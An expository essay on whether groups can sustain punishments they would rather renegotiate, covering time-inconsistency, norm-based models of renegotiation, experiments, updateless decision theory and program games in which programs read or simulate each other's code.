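But on day two, continuing the plan is worth 0, and starting it afresh is worth 0.1. So the person starts afresh on day two and every day after, and indulges every day for a payoff of 0. Kocherlakota's definition gives the same answer. It requires the strategy to be worth the same amount V after every history, so each day's choice has to be lower than the previous day's by V. If V is above 0, the choices eventually fall below 0, which isn't possible, so the best the person can do is V = 0.

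A group has more freedom than a single person. One person can compare any two continuations, so the test requires them all to have the same value. Two players can move between continuations of different value as long as one gains whenever the other loses. The one-round penance in the prisoner's dilemma relies on this. In Farrell and Maskin's stone-scissors-paper game, the two players must get equal payoffs in every continuation, so the group is in the same position as a single person and would cancel any threat.

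### Naive, sophisticated and resolute groups

Strotz takes his epigraph from the *Odyssey*, where Odysseus asks his crew to tie him up and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. Strotz calls this precommitment. Players with nobody to enforce their agreements can't precommit this way, so they are more like Odysseus without the ropes. If he is naive, he plans to sail past the Sirens but then lands on their island. If he is sophisticated, he foresees this and takes another route. If he is resolute, he hears the song and keeps sailing because that was the plan.

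Groups can behave in the same three ways, and Ray's two-round game shows what each is worth. (Matching choices of A, B and C pay each player 4, 3 and 1, and switching to B against A pays 5.) Adding up both rounds without discounting gives these totals:

| Group | Plan | What it does after cheating | Each player's total if nobody cheats | Best total for a cheater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | A, then B, or C after cheating | cancels C and plays B | 7 | 8 |
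| Sophisticated | B, then B | plays B as planned | 6 | 3 |
| Resolute | A, then B, or C after cheating | plays C as planned | 7 | 6 |

A naive group, unlike a naive person, can be lucky enough never to have its plan tested. If all its members believe the threat, nobody cheats, so each gets 7 and the group never finds out that it would have relented instead of punishing. A naive dieter has no such luck, because the second day of the diet always arrives. Once one member of the group realizes that it would relent, that member cheats and gets 8, and the other gets 3.

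A sophisticated group chooses a renegotiation-proof plan. This corresponds to what Strotz calls consistent planning, which means looking for "the best plan among those that he will actually follow." In a game with a known last round, Bernheim and Ray's method of working backward finds such a plan for a group. The rival definitions of renegotiation-proofness for infinite games differ on how a sophisticated group predicts what it will later cancel. Pearce, for instance, insists that what has already happened must affect which statements the players find credible.

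The resolute group gets the most, if it can exist. Strotz would not have called it rational. He writes that a person has no good reason to obey an old plan merely because it used to be optimal, when another plan is optimal now. The philosopher Edward McClennen defends the opposite view in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990).

### Where a group differs from a person

One objection is that a group has no single set of preferences, so it makes little sense to accuse it of reversing them. Combining people's preferences can also create inconsistency that none of them has. Suppose one member has a discount factor of 0.9 and another of 0.5, and the group averages their weights. The weights on three successive rounds are 1, 0.7 and 0.53, which do not shrink by a constant proportion. If the group averages afresh in every round, it can come to reject its earlier plan, as Strotz's eater does. Jackson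 and Yariv argue in *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2012) that such inconsistency is unavoidable for groups whose members differ. Millner and Heal reply in *Time Consistency and Time Invariance in Collective Intertemporal Choice* (2018) that a group can be consistent if it does not require its preferences to look the same from every date. In the example, it could keep the averages it computed at the start, which in effect gives the patient member more say as time passes.

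Renegotiation doesn't depend on the outcome of that dispute. The two players in the prisoner's dilemma have the same discount factor, and they are unanimous both ex ante and ex post. The reversal occurs however a group utility function weights the two players.

Requiring unanimity also limits the argument. When a punishment benefits the injured player, the two players disagree about whether to cancel it, so a ranking based only on unanimous improvements does not rank the two options. A person choosing between two plans normally has some view about which is better. The analogy therefore covers only punishments that hurt everyone, and gives no reason to expect a group to abandon the others. An incomplete ranking can even make consistency easier to achieve. Brendon and Ellison (2017), in *Time-Consistent Institutional Design*, study government policy under a ranking that rules out a choice only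 if it violates a version of the Pareto principle or a simple independence condition. They show that a policy can remain undominated in this sense at every date, even in problems where the policy that is best ex ante does not stay best.

The group's temptation also differs from the dieter's because one of the planners caused it by breaking the agreement. The cheater's failure isn't the only one, though, because the agreement covered this case, and the two players depart from it a second time, now together, when they cancel the punishment. Unlike most people who break a rule, the cheater helps decide whether to cancel their own punishment.

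Frug and Gavan's *On the Impossibility of Stability-Based Equilibria in Infinite Horizon* (2026) gives an example in which the temptation arises even though everyone has kept to the plan. A sender advises a receiver about an unknown number θ, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants to choose a number equal to θ, while the sender wants the choice to be 1/8 higher. Each loses the square of the distance between the choice and what they wanted. The sender learns only whether θ is below 0.4 in period one, then learns θ exactly in period two. The receiver can act after the message in either period, and acting ends the game.

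Ex ante, both prefer the equilibrium in which the sender reports in period one whether θ is below 0.4 and reveals nothing afterwards. The receiver chooses 0.2 after a report of "low" and 0.7 after "high". A sender who knows that θ is low loses 0.029 on average by reporting it honestly and 0.154 by reporting "high", so the sender is honest.

Now suppose the sender has truthfully reported "high". Both know that θ is between 0.4 and 1, and that the sender is about to learn θ exactly. They would both gain from one more message saying whether θ is above or below 0.45. The sender's wish for a higher number rules out a more even split. If they can revise their plan together, they will wait for that message.

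But this gives a better lie to a sender who knows in period one that θ is low. The sender can report "high", wait, and then claim that θ is between 0.4 and 0.45. The receiver then chooses 0.425, and the sender loses 0.023 on average, less than the 0.029 it would lose by being honest. So the receiver can no longer trust the report in period one. In the only renegotiation-proof equilibrium, the sender reveals nothing in period one and says in period two whether θ is above or below 0.25. The receiver's expected loss rises from 0.023 to 0.036, and the sender's rises by the same amount.

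Nobody in this example has cheated or needs to be punished, and tastes are constant. The promise to say nothing useful in period two is valuable only because it keeps the sender honest in period one, and once the sender has reported, both players want to break it. So a defection can lead a group to want to abandon its plan, but the problem can also arise without one.

An economist can object to the whole description by saying that the good plan was never available, so the group did not give it up. Players who know that they will cancel a punishment cannot really agree to carry it out. Strotz himself treats future disobedience as "a further constraint", in addition to the budget, on which plans a person can attain. On this view, a sophisticated group that does its best under its constraints makes no mistake and behaves consistently.

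This is right about the sophisticated group, but the two constraints are of different kinds. A budget limits people whatever they decide to do. The players in Ray's game can't get 7 each because of what they themselves would choose in round two. After a defection, they could play C but would rather play B. If they were disposed to play C then, the plan would be available. Kydland and Prescott judge their policymaker in a similar way. They say it is "hard to fault" someone who makes the best choice at each date, but they still call the resulting policy suboptimal.

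So the analogy holds as a claim that the loss comes from the group's own later choices. It doesn't show that those choices are irrational, and Strotz's view of old plans implies that they aren't.

### When a group cannot settle which plans will last

A sophisticated group has to know which plans it would keep. Frug and Gavan show that this question can lack a consistent answer. They ask for a way to sort the equilibria of a game, and of every continuation of it, into good ones that survive renegotiation and bad ones that don't. The sorting has to meet two conditions:

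- A good equilibrium never leads to a point where the players would all rather switch to another good one. (Some may be indifferent, as long as at least one strictly gains.)
- A bad equilibrium always has some chance of leading to such a point.

In their communication games, such a sorting always exists if there is a last period, because one can start there and work backward. With infinitely many periods, it may not exist at all. In their counterexample, the sender wants the receiver's choice to be 1/12 too high and learns about θ from the bottom up. By period j, the sender knows θ exactly if it is no higher than

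xⱼ = (1/3) × j/(j + 1),

and otherwise knows only that it is higher. The thresholds are 1/6, 2/9, 1/4 and so on, and they approach 1/3 without reaching it. In any equilibrium, the sender can make at most one informative report, saying in some period j whether θ is above xⱼ. Both players prefer a later report to an earlier one, because later thresholds divide the possibilities more evenly.

Suppose somebody has sorted the equilibria successfully. All the good ones must place the report in the same period, say period 5, because otherwise the players would switch from the earlier report to the later one. An equilibrium with the report in period 6 is then bad, so the players would leave it for a good one at some point, which can only be after a report of "high" in period 6, when they would like another report in a later period, say period 9. For that continuation to be good, the players must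 be willing to stop talking after period 9.

Consider the plan to say nothing until period 9, report then, and stop. The players would not revise this plan after the report. If the plan is bad, they must prefer to switch, at some date before the report, to a good continuation with an even later report. The same reasoning applies to that later report, and each step moves the date of revision closer to the start. After finitely many steps, this reaches a good equilibrium of the original game whose report comes after period 5, which contradicts the assumption that the report comes in period 5 in all good equilibria.

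The proof depends on the players renegotiating for any gain, however small. After a report of "high" in period k, a further report can add at most 1/(18(k + 1)) to either player's expected payoff. If the players ignore gains of 0.01 or less, they will not renegotiate after such a report in period 5 or later, provided that the receiver acts on it immediately. If the receiver waits, the sender may learn something that makes a further report worth more, and the players may then renegotiate.

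This result concerns communication with private information, and it doesn't show that the repeated prisoner's dilemma has the same defect. Frug and Gavan note that other economists have proved that related solutions exist for infinitely repeated games. But the lack of a best date for the report is not the only reason for the failure. In a variant, Frug and Gavan add negative values of θ and an earlier period in which the sender learns whether θ is negative. In the best equilibrium ex ante, the sender now reports only whether θ is negative, and the players can carry this out in finite time. There is still no consistent sorting, because a report that θ is not negative returns the players to the original game. A sophisticated group therefore has no consistent account of which plans it would keep, whereas a resolute group could adopt the best equilibrium and stop talking after the first report.

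## The view that norms can hold against renegotiation without a special decision theory

Farrell and Maskin assume that once players agree on a new plan, the old one has no further effect. Several economists drop this assumption. In their models, the original agreement still affects what happens after the players have talked, so punishments that hurt everyone can deter ordinary self-interested players, even if none of them is resolute or updateless.

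### A norm that any player can bring back

DeMarzo (1988), in *Coalitions and Sustainable Social Norms in Repeated Games*, assumes that an influential social norm supports the original agreement. As Farrell and Maskin describe the model, players can leave the norm only for a plan that benefits everyone involved at every later point of the game, not just when they agree to it. This amounts to letting any player insist on returning to the norm at any time, even one round after accepting a new deal.

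Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation pays 2 each, the norm is that both players cooperate, but if one cheats, both defect for one round and then go back to cooperating whatever happened in that round. A cheater gets 3 and then 0 instead of 2 and then 2, so the norm deters cheating when δ is at least 1/2. It is not weakly renegotiation-proof, because both players would rather skip the punishment round.

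Suppose player 1 cheats and then proposes skipping the punishment. Player 2 agrees, but defects anyway and gets 3 instead of 2. Player 1 would like to retaliate in the next round, but player 2 can insist on the norm, under which the punishment is over and both cooperate, so player 2 loses nothing by breaking the new deal. Player 1 has the same opportunity, so each expects the other to defect, and both defect, as the norm required. Adding a sanction to the deal, such as another round of mutual defection if anyone breaks it, would not help. That round would be worse for both players than following the norm, so the player who broke the deal would invoke the norm.

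*Extending Renegotiation-Proofness to Infinite Horizon Games* (Asheim 1988) uses a similar idea. Farrell and Maskin single out the trick of pretending to agree, which lets the injured player hurt the cheater more than the intended punishment would have. In the example above, player 1 gets −1 from the broken deal and 0 from the punishment. In other games, a player who breaks the new deal may also depart from the punishment the norm prescribed. Asheim's norm treats this as a simultaneous defection by both players and doesn't punish it. So the cheater has reason to distrust any offer of forgiveness, even one that would help both players if they kept to it.

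DeMarzo finds that this recovers a great deal of cooperation. In every game, patient players can sustain any efficient payoffs that give each of them more than the minimax level. In a class of two-player games, they can also sustain inefficient payoffs above that level.

In the stone-scissors-paper game, weak renegotiation-proofness limited the players to 1/3 each, but a norm can give them an average of 1/2. Suppose the norm is to take turns winning and to answer any departure with ten rounds of random play. A cheater gains at most 1 and then loses about 1.67 over the ten rounds. An agreement to take turns during those ten rounds as well would fail. In the tenth round, one player would have to lose on purpose, and that player would do better to break the agreement, because turn-taking resumes in the next round anyway. The same reasoning then applies to the ninth round, and so on back to the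 first.

The right to insist protects permanent punishments less well. If the norm is to defect forever after any breach, the players can agree to cooperate again, with the norm's permanent defection as the sanction for the next breach. Nobody would gain by invoking the norm while that deal lasted. The norm works best if it gives the players something good after the punishment, which they can fall back on when a new deal goes wrong.

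### Proposals that backfire

*Contestable Norms* (Safronov and Strulovici, 2018) models renegotiation as part of the game, whereas DeMarzo and Asheim describe only which deals would last. After each round, one of two players may get a chance to propose a new plan for the rest of the game, and the other accepts or rejects it. If the plan is accepted, they carry it out. If not, they follow whatever the norm prescribes after a rejection, which can depend on who made the proposal.

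Suppose the players are in a punishment phase worth 0.3 to each, and player 1 proposes returning to full cooperation, worth 2 to each. Under the norm, a rejection leads to a continuation worth 0.2 to player 1 and 2.5 to player 2. Player 2 would reject the offer, since 2.5 is more than 2. Player 1 foresees this and makes no offer, since 0.3 is more than 0.2. The punishment continues although both would gain from cancelling it and either could propose it. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, an earlier version of the paper, compares this with bribery, where someone who refuses a bribe and exposes it may earn a reward while the person who offered it is punished. Begging player 2 to ignore the norm once doesn't help player 1, because that is also a proposal covered by the norm.

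This works only if the norm can offer the other player something better than the proposal. Player 1 can get around it by proposing the outcome that player 2 likes best of all, because no reward for refusing could be better than that. So player 1 can't be held far below what player 1 would get from player 2's favourite outcome, as long as chances to propose come often. Let mᵢ be player i's minimax payoff and let bᵢ be what player i gets at the other player's favourite outcome, chosen from those that give both at least their minimax payoffs. Let q measure how often chances to propose arise. Safronov and Strulovici prove that a norm must give each player at least

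mᵢ + (q / (2 + q)) × (bᵢ − mᵢ).

When q = 0, nobody can propose anything, and the folk theorem holds again. As q grows, the bound rises towards bᵢ. Conversely, patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each of them more than bᵢ, however large q is.

For example, two people each choose one of two joint projects. They get 3 and 2 if both choose the first, 2 and 3 if both choose the second, and nothing if they choose differently. Each player's minimax payoff is 1.2, and without renegotiation a norm could leave both only slightly above that. With renegotiation, each must get at least 1.6 when q = 2, and at least 2 when chances to propose are very frequent. A norm that gives them 2.1 each can still survive, although they could get 5 in total.

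In the prisoner's dilemma, renegotiation makes no difference to patient players. Player 2's favourite outcome leaves player 1 with 0, player 1's minimax payoff, so every pair in V* is sustainable. The players can sustain full cooperation, which gives them 2 each, but also a norm that keeps both at 0.1 forever. But if a game's only efficient outcome is best for both players, frequent proposals guarantee that they reach it.

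So inefficiency can persist even though the players are patient, know everything relevant, and can talk as often as they like. Its extent depends on how much their interests conflict. Money can make it worse, because a fine on the proposer can pay for a reward to the person who refuses. Safronov and Strulovici mention foot-binding in China, which outlasted several attempted bans over the centuries. The example fits their account, but doesn't show that punishing reformers kept the practice going.

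Accepted proposals are binding in this model, which seems to give the players a power to commit that real negotiators lack. Safronov and Strulovici answer that their bounds stay the same if players need to honour only credible proposals. They call a proposal credible if players would respond to any breach of it by returning to the old norm.

### What happens when talks fail

In *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games With Bargaining* (Miller and Watson 2013), the players renegotiate, but a cheater still ends up worse off. In each round, the players first talk and can pay each other money, and then choose their actions. Any agreement they reach gives them the highest total payoff they can sustain, and they divide the gain over disagreement according to their bargaining power. If talks fail, nobody pays anything, and they play a predetermined continuation, which can be bad for both of them.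 They talk again in the next round. The threat of disagreement deters cheating, even though the players always agree in equilibrium.

Miller and Watson illustrate this with the prisoner's dilemma in an earlier draft, *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games with Renegotiation*. The figures here apply their method to the payoffs used so far, with equal bargaining power and δ = 0.9. After player 1 cheats, the plan is that if talks fail, player 1 cooperates for a round while player 2 defects. Counting later rounds, disagreement is worth 0.9 to player 1 and 2.9 to player 2, for a total of 3.8. Going straight back to mutual cooperation is worth 4 in total, so they agree to do that and split the gain of 0.2 equally. Player 1 makes a payment to player 2 that leaves player 1 with 1 and player 2 with 3.

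Before cheating, player 1 could therefore expect

0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2,

compared with 2 for staying honest. If talks did fail, player 1 could refuse to cooperate during the next round, but would then face the same poor bargaining position again. That is worth 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, no better than going along. The players cancel the wasteful part of the punishment, just as Farrell and Maskin say they will, but a cheater still loses because the cancellation has a price.

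Miller and Watson show that such equilibria exist for every discount factor and that all of them give the same total payoff. Whether patient players reach efficiency depends on the stage game and on how they bargain. Suppose a worker can make an effort that lowers the worker's payoff by 1 and raises the employer's by 3, and the employer can pay only during talks. If the employer has all the bargaining power, the worker never gets more than the value of disagreement, which is 0 because the employer pays no wages when talks fail. The worker expects 0 whether or not they have worked hard in the past, so they have no reason to make the effort, however patient both are. If the worker has even a small share of the bargaining power, effort becomes possible when both are patient enough, because the worker then has something to lose.

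Miller and Watson require that play under disagreement not depend on how the talks broke down, so a norm can't punish someone for making an offer. Safronov and Strulovici allow such punishment. They point out that without this requirement, bargaining would no longer limit what a norm could sustain in Miller and Watson's model. The better assumption probably varies from case to case. Two firms discussing a contract are unlikely to hold an offer against each other, but somebody who suggests abandoning a religious custom may well lose their standing.

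### Deals within a subgroup

With three or more players, a few of them can make a deal that leaves out the rest. Ali and Liu (2026), in *Coalitions in Repeated Games*, ask when the prospect of future rewards and punishments stops them. In their example, Ann, Bella and Carol decide every month who will share a room for two. Each row gives one person's payoff from each roommate, or from being left out:

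| | with Ann | with Bella | with Carol | left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | – | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Bella** | 2 | – | 3 | 1 |
| **Carol** | 3 | 2 | – | 1 |

If they chose only once, no arrangement would be stable. When Ann and Bella share the room, for instance, Bella and Carol would both gain by moving in together. But suppose everyone expects that if they do, Ann and Carol will share the room from the next month on. Bella would get 3 for one month and 1 afterwards, instead of 2 every month. She turns Carol down if

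3(1 − δ) + δ ≤ 2,

that is, if δ is at least 1/2. The punishment is stable for the same reason. If Ann and Bella tried to break up the new pair, Bella and Carol would share the room afterwards and Ann would be left out.

Carol would gain from the first deal both now and later, but she needs Bella's consent, so it is enough to punish Bella. Ali and Liu find that this works generally. A group can resist punishment only if its members' interests are closely aligned. Otherwise, the other players can split the group by threatening one member. This also explains why permanent mutual defection usually fails their test. It treats all players alike, so they all have the same reason to cancel it.

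The result still holds when people can pay each other, as long as everybody can see who pays whom, because later punishments can then depend on the payments. It fails when payments are secret, because a norm can't penalize a side deal that nobody else can see. In Ali and Liu's model of a labour market, if only the employer and the worker know the wage, the threat of future punishment has no effect, and the market can sustain only what would be stable in a single round.

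Safronov and Strulovici also extend their model to groups. They find that norms able to withstand proposals always exist if changing the norm takes unanimous consent, but may not exist if a simple majority is enough.

### Experiments on talking after a defection

Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, tested whether a second conversation makes people lenient. They used a two-round game similar to Ray's, where the threat is a bad outcome in the second round. Letting people talk again between the rounds increased cooperation, although in theory it should undermine it. The most effective messages before play began were credible threats to punish cheating.

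Talk strengthened cooperation overall in this experiment, but players did not necessarily carry out more punishments. A scolding from the person one has just cheated may be unpleasant enough to deter cheating, and the injured player gives up almost nothing by delivering it. The result counts against the prediction that talk will destroy cooperation, but it doesn't show which of the models above, if any, explains why cooperation increased.

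*Renegotiation Proofness and Climate Agreements* (Helland and Hovi 2008) tests the theory less directly. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with many players, renegotiation-proofness implies that more people will cooperate when cooperating costs more, and that the number who cooperate does not depend on group size. The experiment gave very little support to either prediction. This is evidence against a particular model of climate agreements, and people may depart from its predictions for reasons unrelated to renegotiation.

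### Where the norm gets its authority

Updatelessness was meant to explain how players could carry out a punishment that they would all rather cancel. The models of DeMarzo, Asheim, and Safronov and Strulovici explain this with players who do what is best for themselves at every step. Player 2 rejects a truce because player 2 does better by rejecting it, or player 1 doesn't offer one because offering it would leave player 1 worse off. Miller and Watson instead explain how deterrence can survive when players do cancel the punishment.

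All of these explanations require some part of the old arrangement to survive renegotiation. In DeMarzo's and Asheim's models, a player who invokes the norm must be able to count on the other to follow it again. In Safronov and Strulovici's model, both players must expect a rejection to be followed by the reward for one and the penalty for the other. Miller and Watson's players must believe that they would play badly for a round if they failed to agree. Farrell and Maskin's players have no such beliefs. The payoffs of the stage game don't determine which beliefs are right.

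Ramey and Watson (1999), in *Conditioning Institutions and Renegotiation*, suggest that the authority can come from outside the relationship. Suppose the society around two players calls their relationship "dysfunctional" after one of them has cheated, and "fine" again once both have defected in the same round. The players cooperate when their relationship is fine and defect when it is dysfunctional, which produces the same one-round punishment as before. If they tried to cooperate while it was dysfunctional, the label would stay the same whether or not one of them cheated, so nothing would deter cheating. As long as they base their behaviour only on the label, they have no better plan in either state.

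The label is useful because the players can't change it by agreeing to see their history differently. If they kept their own record instead, they could declare the relationship fine right after a defection, which would remove the threat of punishment. Ramey and Watson find that a more precise language can even make cooperation harder, because it gives the players more ways to reinterpret what has happened.

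## The view that an updateless agent carries out the punishment

A norm protects a punishment from renegotiation only while the players expect the norm to survive their talks. An updateless agent doesn't need that expectation, because it keeps to the policy that was best before play began. Whether that policy includes punishing depends on how much the other player can learn about the policy in advance.

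### Choosing a whole policy at once

The theory began with a puzzle about a single agent. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, Vladimir Nesov introduced counterfactual mugging in March 2009. In this bet, an agent must decide whether to hand over $100 after a coin has landed heads. Wei Dai's post followed on 13 August and did not yet use the name "updateless decision theory".

*Towards a New Decision Theory* presents the choice from the position of an AI's decision algorithm, S. S receives a string X, which holds all its memories and observations, and returns an output Y. Returning Y instead of Z changes what happens in every program that runs S, or anything logically equivalent to S, on X. The agent picks the output with the best expected consequences across all the worlds it cares about. It never sets a world's probability to zero, even when X seems to rule that world out. In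 the coin bet, the world where the coin landed tails still counts after the agent sees heads, because the predictor in that world pays according to what S would do on heads.

In this first version, the agent chose its output for each observation separately, which turned out to be a flaw. LessWrong's entry on the theory illustrates the flaw with an agent that sees the result of a coin toss and then chooses between $10 and $20. It gets nothing unless its choice matches the one it would have made if the coin had landed the other way. If it expects that it would have taken $10 in the other case, it takes $10 in this one too, although it could have had $20 in both. In February 2010, Dai corrected this by having the agent choose its outputs for all observations together.

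McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes out the corrected rule. Let f be a policy, which assigns an output to every possible input. Let E be a way the world might go, let U(E) be its utility, and let M(f, E) be the probability that the world goes that way if the agent adopts f. The expected utility of the policy is

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E), summed over every E.

The agent finds the policy f* that maximizes EU(f). When it later receives the input X, it returns f*(X). The choice of f* does not depend on the input, so an agent that remembers f* never has to calculate an expected utility again.

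An updateless agent can still learn. In another of Dai's examples, an AI predicts the colour of each ball drawn from an urn with five red and five white balls. After one red ball is drawn, the best policy gives the next ball a 4/9 chance of being red, as ordinary updating would. The AI's predictions don't influence the balls, so EU(f) splits into a separate term for each thing the AI might have seen, and the best policy gives the best answer to each. An updateless agent acts differently from an updating one only when its answer to one observation affects what happens in cases where it doesn't make that observation. Punishment is such a case, because what a player would do after a defection affects whether the other player defects.

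### An offer to renegotiate is one more observation

Farrell and Maskin's players accept an offer to overlook a defection whenever it leaves both better off. For an updateless agent, the defection and the offer are both part of the input X. Such an offer is foreseeable before the first round, so the policy already specifies a response to it.

It matters here that the agent chooses all its answers together. Suppose player A cheats player B and then either proposes a truce or says nothing. If B would relent in either case, A will cheat and then do whichever makes B relent. Holding firm in only one case therefore doesn't deter A, and an agent that chose each answer separately could get stuck relenting in both. Under the corrected rule, the agent directly compares holding firm in both cases with relenting in both.

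One updateless player is enough to keep a punishment going, because both players must agree to cancel it. But an updateless B protects only itself. If A is an ordinary player who accepts any truce that benefits them both, B gains by cheating and then proposing one. Deterring both players from cheating therefore requires both to refuse such truces.

### The 2009 exchange about costly punishment

Later in 2009, LessWrong contributors discussed a puzzle about probabilities that some of them blamed on updating. The economist Robin Hanson objected that game theory is full of time-inconsistent choices that have nothing to do with such puzzles. Dai replied that updateless theory seemed to solve every case involving one agent, but that games between several agents were still an open problem. Hanson found this exception odd, because the ordinary cases in game theory all involve several agents, and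 he gave a simple example. First A decides whether to cheat B for some gain. Then B decides whether to punish A at some loss to B. Before the game, B would like to commit to punishing, but once A has cheated, B would rather not.

Dai blamed the inconsistency on B updating on A's cheating, which means treating it as a fact that B's decision can no longer affect. If A can simulate or accurately predict B, and both know this, then B's decision to punish makes it more likely that A predicted punishment, and so less likely that A cheated. Dai added that this did not settle the question, because A could adopt a policy of cheating no matter what B does.

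Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been developing a related theory called timeless decision theory, agreed that an updateless B punishes the cheater and so makes the same decision before and after the cheating. His own theory had difficulty with the case. A timeless agent treats its decision as the output of a computation that others may be predicting, but it updates on what it sees. This works when a driver will rescue a hitchhiker stranded in the desert only if the driver predicts that the hitchhiker will pay on reaching town. Once in town, a timeless hitchhiker pays, reasoning that someone who wasn't going to pay would not have got the ride. The ride fits what the hitchhiker believed about the driver, but A's cheating contradicts B's belief that A would not cheat someone who punishes. After updating on the cheating, B may have no motive left to punish it.

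### When punishing is the better policy

Some numbers show what an updateless B has to weigh. Suppose that being cheated costs B 3 and that punishing costs B 1 more. A cheats unless deterred. Let r be the prior probability that A foresees B's policy and that a policy of punishing deters A. Then

- EU(punish) = r × 0 + (1 − r) × (−4) = −4(1 − r)
- EU(relent) = −3

Punishing is the better policy when 4(1 − r) is less than 3, that is, when r is more than 1/4.

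| r | Value of punishing | Value of relenting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −3 |
| 0.25 | −3 | −3 |
| 0.5 | −2 | −3 |
| 0.9 | −0.4 | −3 |

For any loss L from being cheated and any cost c of punishing, a policy of punishing saves B the loss L with probability r and costs B an extra c with probability 1 − r. It is therefore worth having when rL > (1 − r)c, or

r > c / (L + c).

The calculation has the same form as the one for the coin bet. After being cheated, an updating B knows the threat has failed and compares only −4 with −3, while an updateless B still counts the cases in which the threat would have worked.

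People who would never cheat anyway don't affect the threshold, because B loses nothing to them under either policy. So r is the share of would-be cheaters whom the policy deters. In LessWrong's example, Alice considers beating Bob up over a small theft. If the theft costs her 1 and revenge costs her another 4, she should be vengeful only if that would deter more than four-fifths of would-be thieves.

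A policy also covers whether to trust the partner, which can require much more confidence than punishing does. In Ray's two-round game, the injured player loses 4 when the partner cheats and 2 more by carrying out the second-round punishment, so the threshold for punishing is 2/6, or 1/3. But the players could instead make the modest agreement, which needs no threat and is worth 6 to each over the two rounds. The ambitious agreement is worth 7 if the partner complies and 1 if the partner cheats and both suffer the punishment, for an average of 1 + 6r. That is more than 6 only if r is above 5/6. At r = 0.5, an updateless player that had to trust the partner would punish a breach, but it would not enter the ambitious agreement if it had a choice.

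### The surprised punisher

Yudkowsky soon saw a possible problem for updateless theory as well. Suppose B is certain that A reads B's policy correctly and never cheats a punisher. B then believes that A cannot have cheated if B punishes. If A has cheated anyway and B is about to punish, B faces a contradiction. An updateless algorithm works by tracing the logical consequences of its outputs, and it isn't clear what it would conclude in this case.

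Nesov replied that B should not have been certain. If the prior leaves some chance that A cheats despite the threat, B expects to have to punish sometimes, and does so if the odds under that prior favour it. If they don't, because punishing would do B too much harm, an updateless B does not punish A. Yudkowsky called this the convenient case and asked what happens if A's cheating means that B was mistaken about which algorithm A runs. Nesov answered that a decision algorithm should never be mistaken, only uncertain.

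The formula supports Nesov. With r = 0.99, punishing is worth −0.04, and one would-be cheater in a hundred cheats and is punished, as B's prior allowed. Even with r = 1, punishing has the higher value, at 0 against −3. An agent that has stored f* then looks up its answer without reasoning about the impossible situation it is in.

This doesn't help an agent whose prior is bad. If B believes that r is 0.9 when the threat really deters only one would-be cheater in ten, B loses 3.6 on average by punishing, instead of 3, and keeps punishing. B's policy can take some kinds of evidence about r into account. Reports of how often other people's threats succeed don't depend on B's policy, so B can learn from them as the AI learns from the urn. Being cheated is also evidence that r is low, but a policy of relenting on that evidence would deter nobody who could foresee it, because cheating B once would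 make B give up.

### Can the other player see the policy?

This argument depends on r, and a classical game theorist would say that r is normally zero because players see each other's actions but not each other's intentions. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion explained why words don't reveal intentions either, using the example of someone who taps a baseball bat and talks about having beaten up people who defected. If such threats worked, it would be smart to make them even with no intention of carrying them out, so a listener learns nothing from them.

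An updateless agent accepts this conclusion. If nobody can tell whether it would punish, r is zero and the best policy is to relent. A comment under *Towards a New Decision Theory* describes a similar case, in which two people each design an AI for a single prisoner's dilemma and neither AI can see the other's code. The commenter sees nothing irrational in defecting when two people play such a game, and so concludes that both should program their AIs to defect.

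A record of past punishments would be better evidence than a threat. But if there is such a record, a classical theorist will say the players are in a repeated game, where an ordinary player may also punish to protect a reputation. An updateless agent has a distinctive reason to punish only if the other player can learn about the policy itself.

### Programs that read each other

In a program game, each player submits a program to act for them, and each program can read the others before it acts. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that this makes cooperation an equilibrium even in a prisoner's dilemma played once. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) describe his example, CliqueBot, in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. CliqueBot cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. With the payoffs used so far, two copies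 get 2 each. A player who submits any other program against CliqueBot faces defection and gets at most 0.

In Hanson's case, B could submit a program that punishes cheating. If A's program reads it first and responds sensibly, r is 1. B doesn't have to be updateless to do this, because submitting a program is a commitment, like Odysseus's ropes. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, note that work on program games usually treats the people who submit the programs as rational players, but not the programs themselves. An agent whose own code implements the updateless rule is already such a program, so it needs no separate commitment if others can read its code. If B is an ordinary agent, having readable code doesn't help it, because A would see that B is going to relent.

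CliqueBot defects even against a program that differs from it only in the name of one variable. DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") avoids this by searching for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates only if it finds one. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each must first prove that the other will cooperate. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Roughly, the theorem is that if a system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself.

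CupodBot, the mirror image of this program, cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Duclaux and colleagues proved the outcome when the two meet, which had been an open problem. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, so the two must choose opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects, getting 3 while CupodBot gets −1. A program that punishes only after finding a proof that its opponent will defect can therefore be exploited, even though it can read its opponent perfectly.

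### Simulating the other player

A program can also find out what another would do by running it. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) studies such programs, which are less brittle because they respond the same way to any two programs that behave alike. The paper builds on a program, published by Caspar Oesterheld in 2019, that simulates how its opponent would play against it and then copies that action. Two such programs would simulate each other forever, so each is given a small probability ε of cooperating without running a simulation.

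An opponent that always defects gets 3 with probability ε and 0 otherwise, compared with 2 for cooperating, so defecting is worse on average as long as ε is below 2/3. Cooper and colleagues generalise this program and prove a folk theorem for the new version when the programs share a source of random numbers. Without one, simulation cannot support everything that Tennenholtz's programs can.

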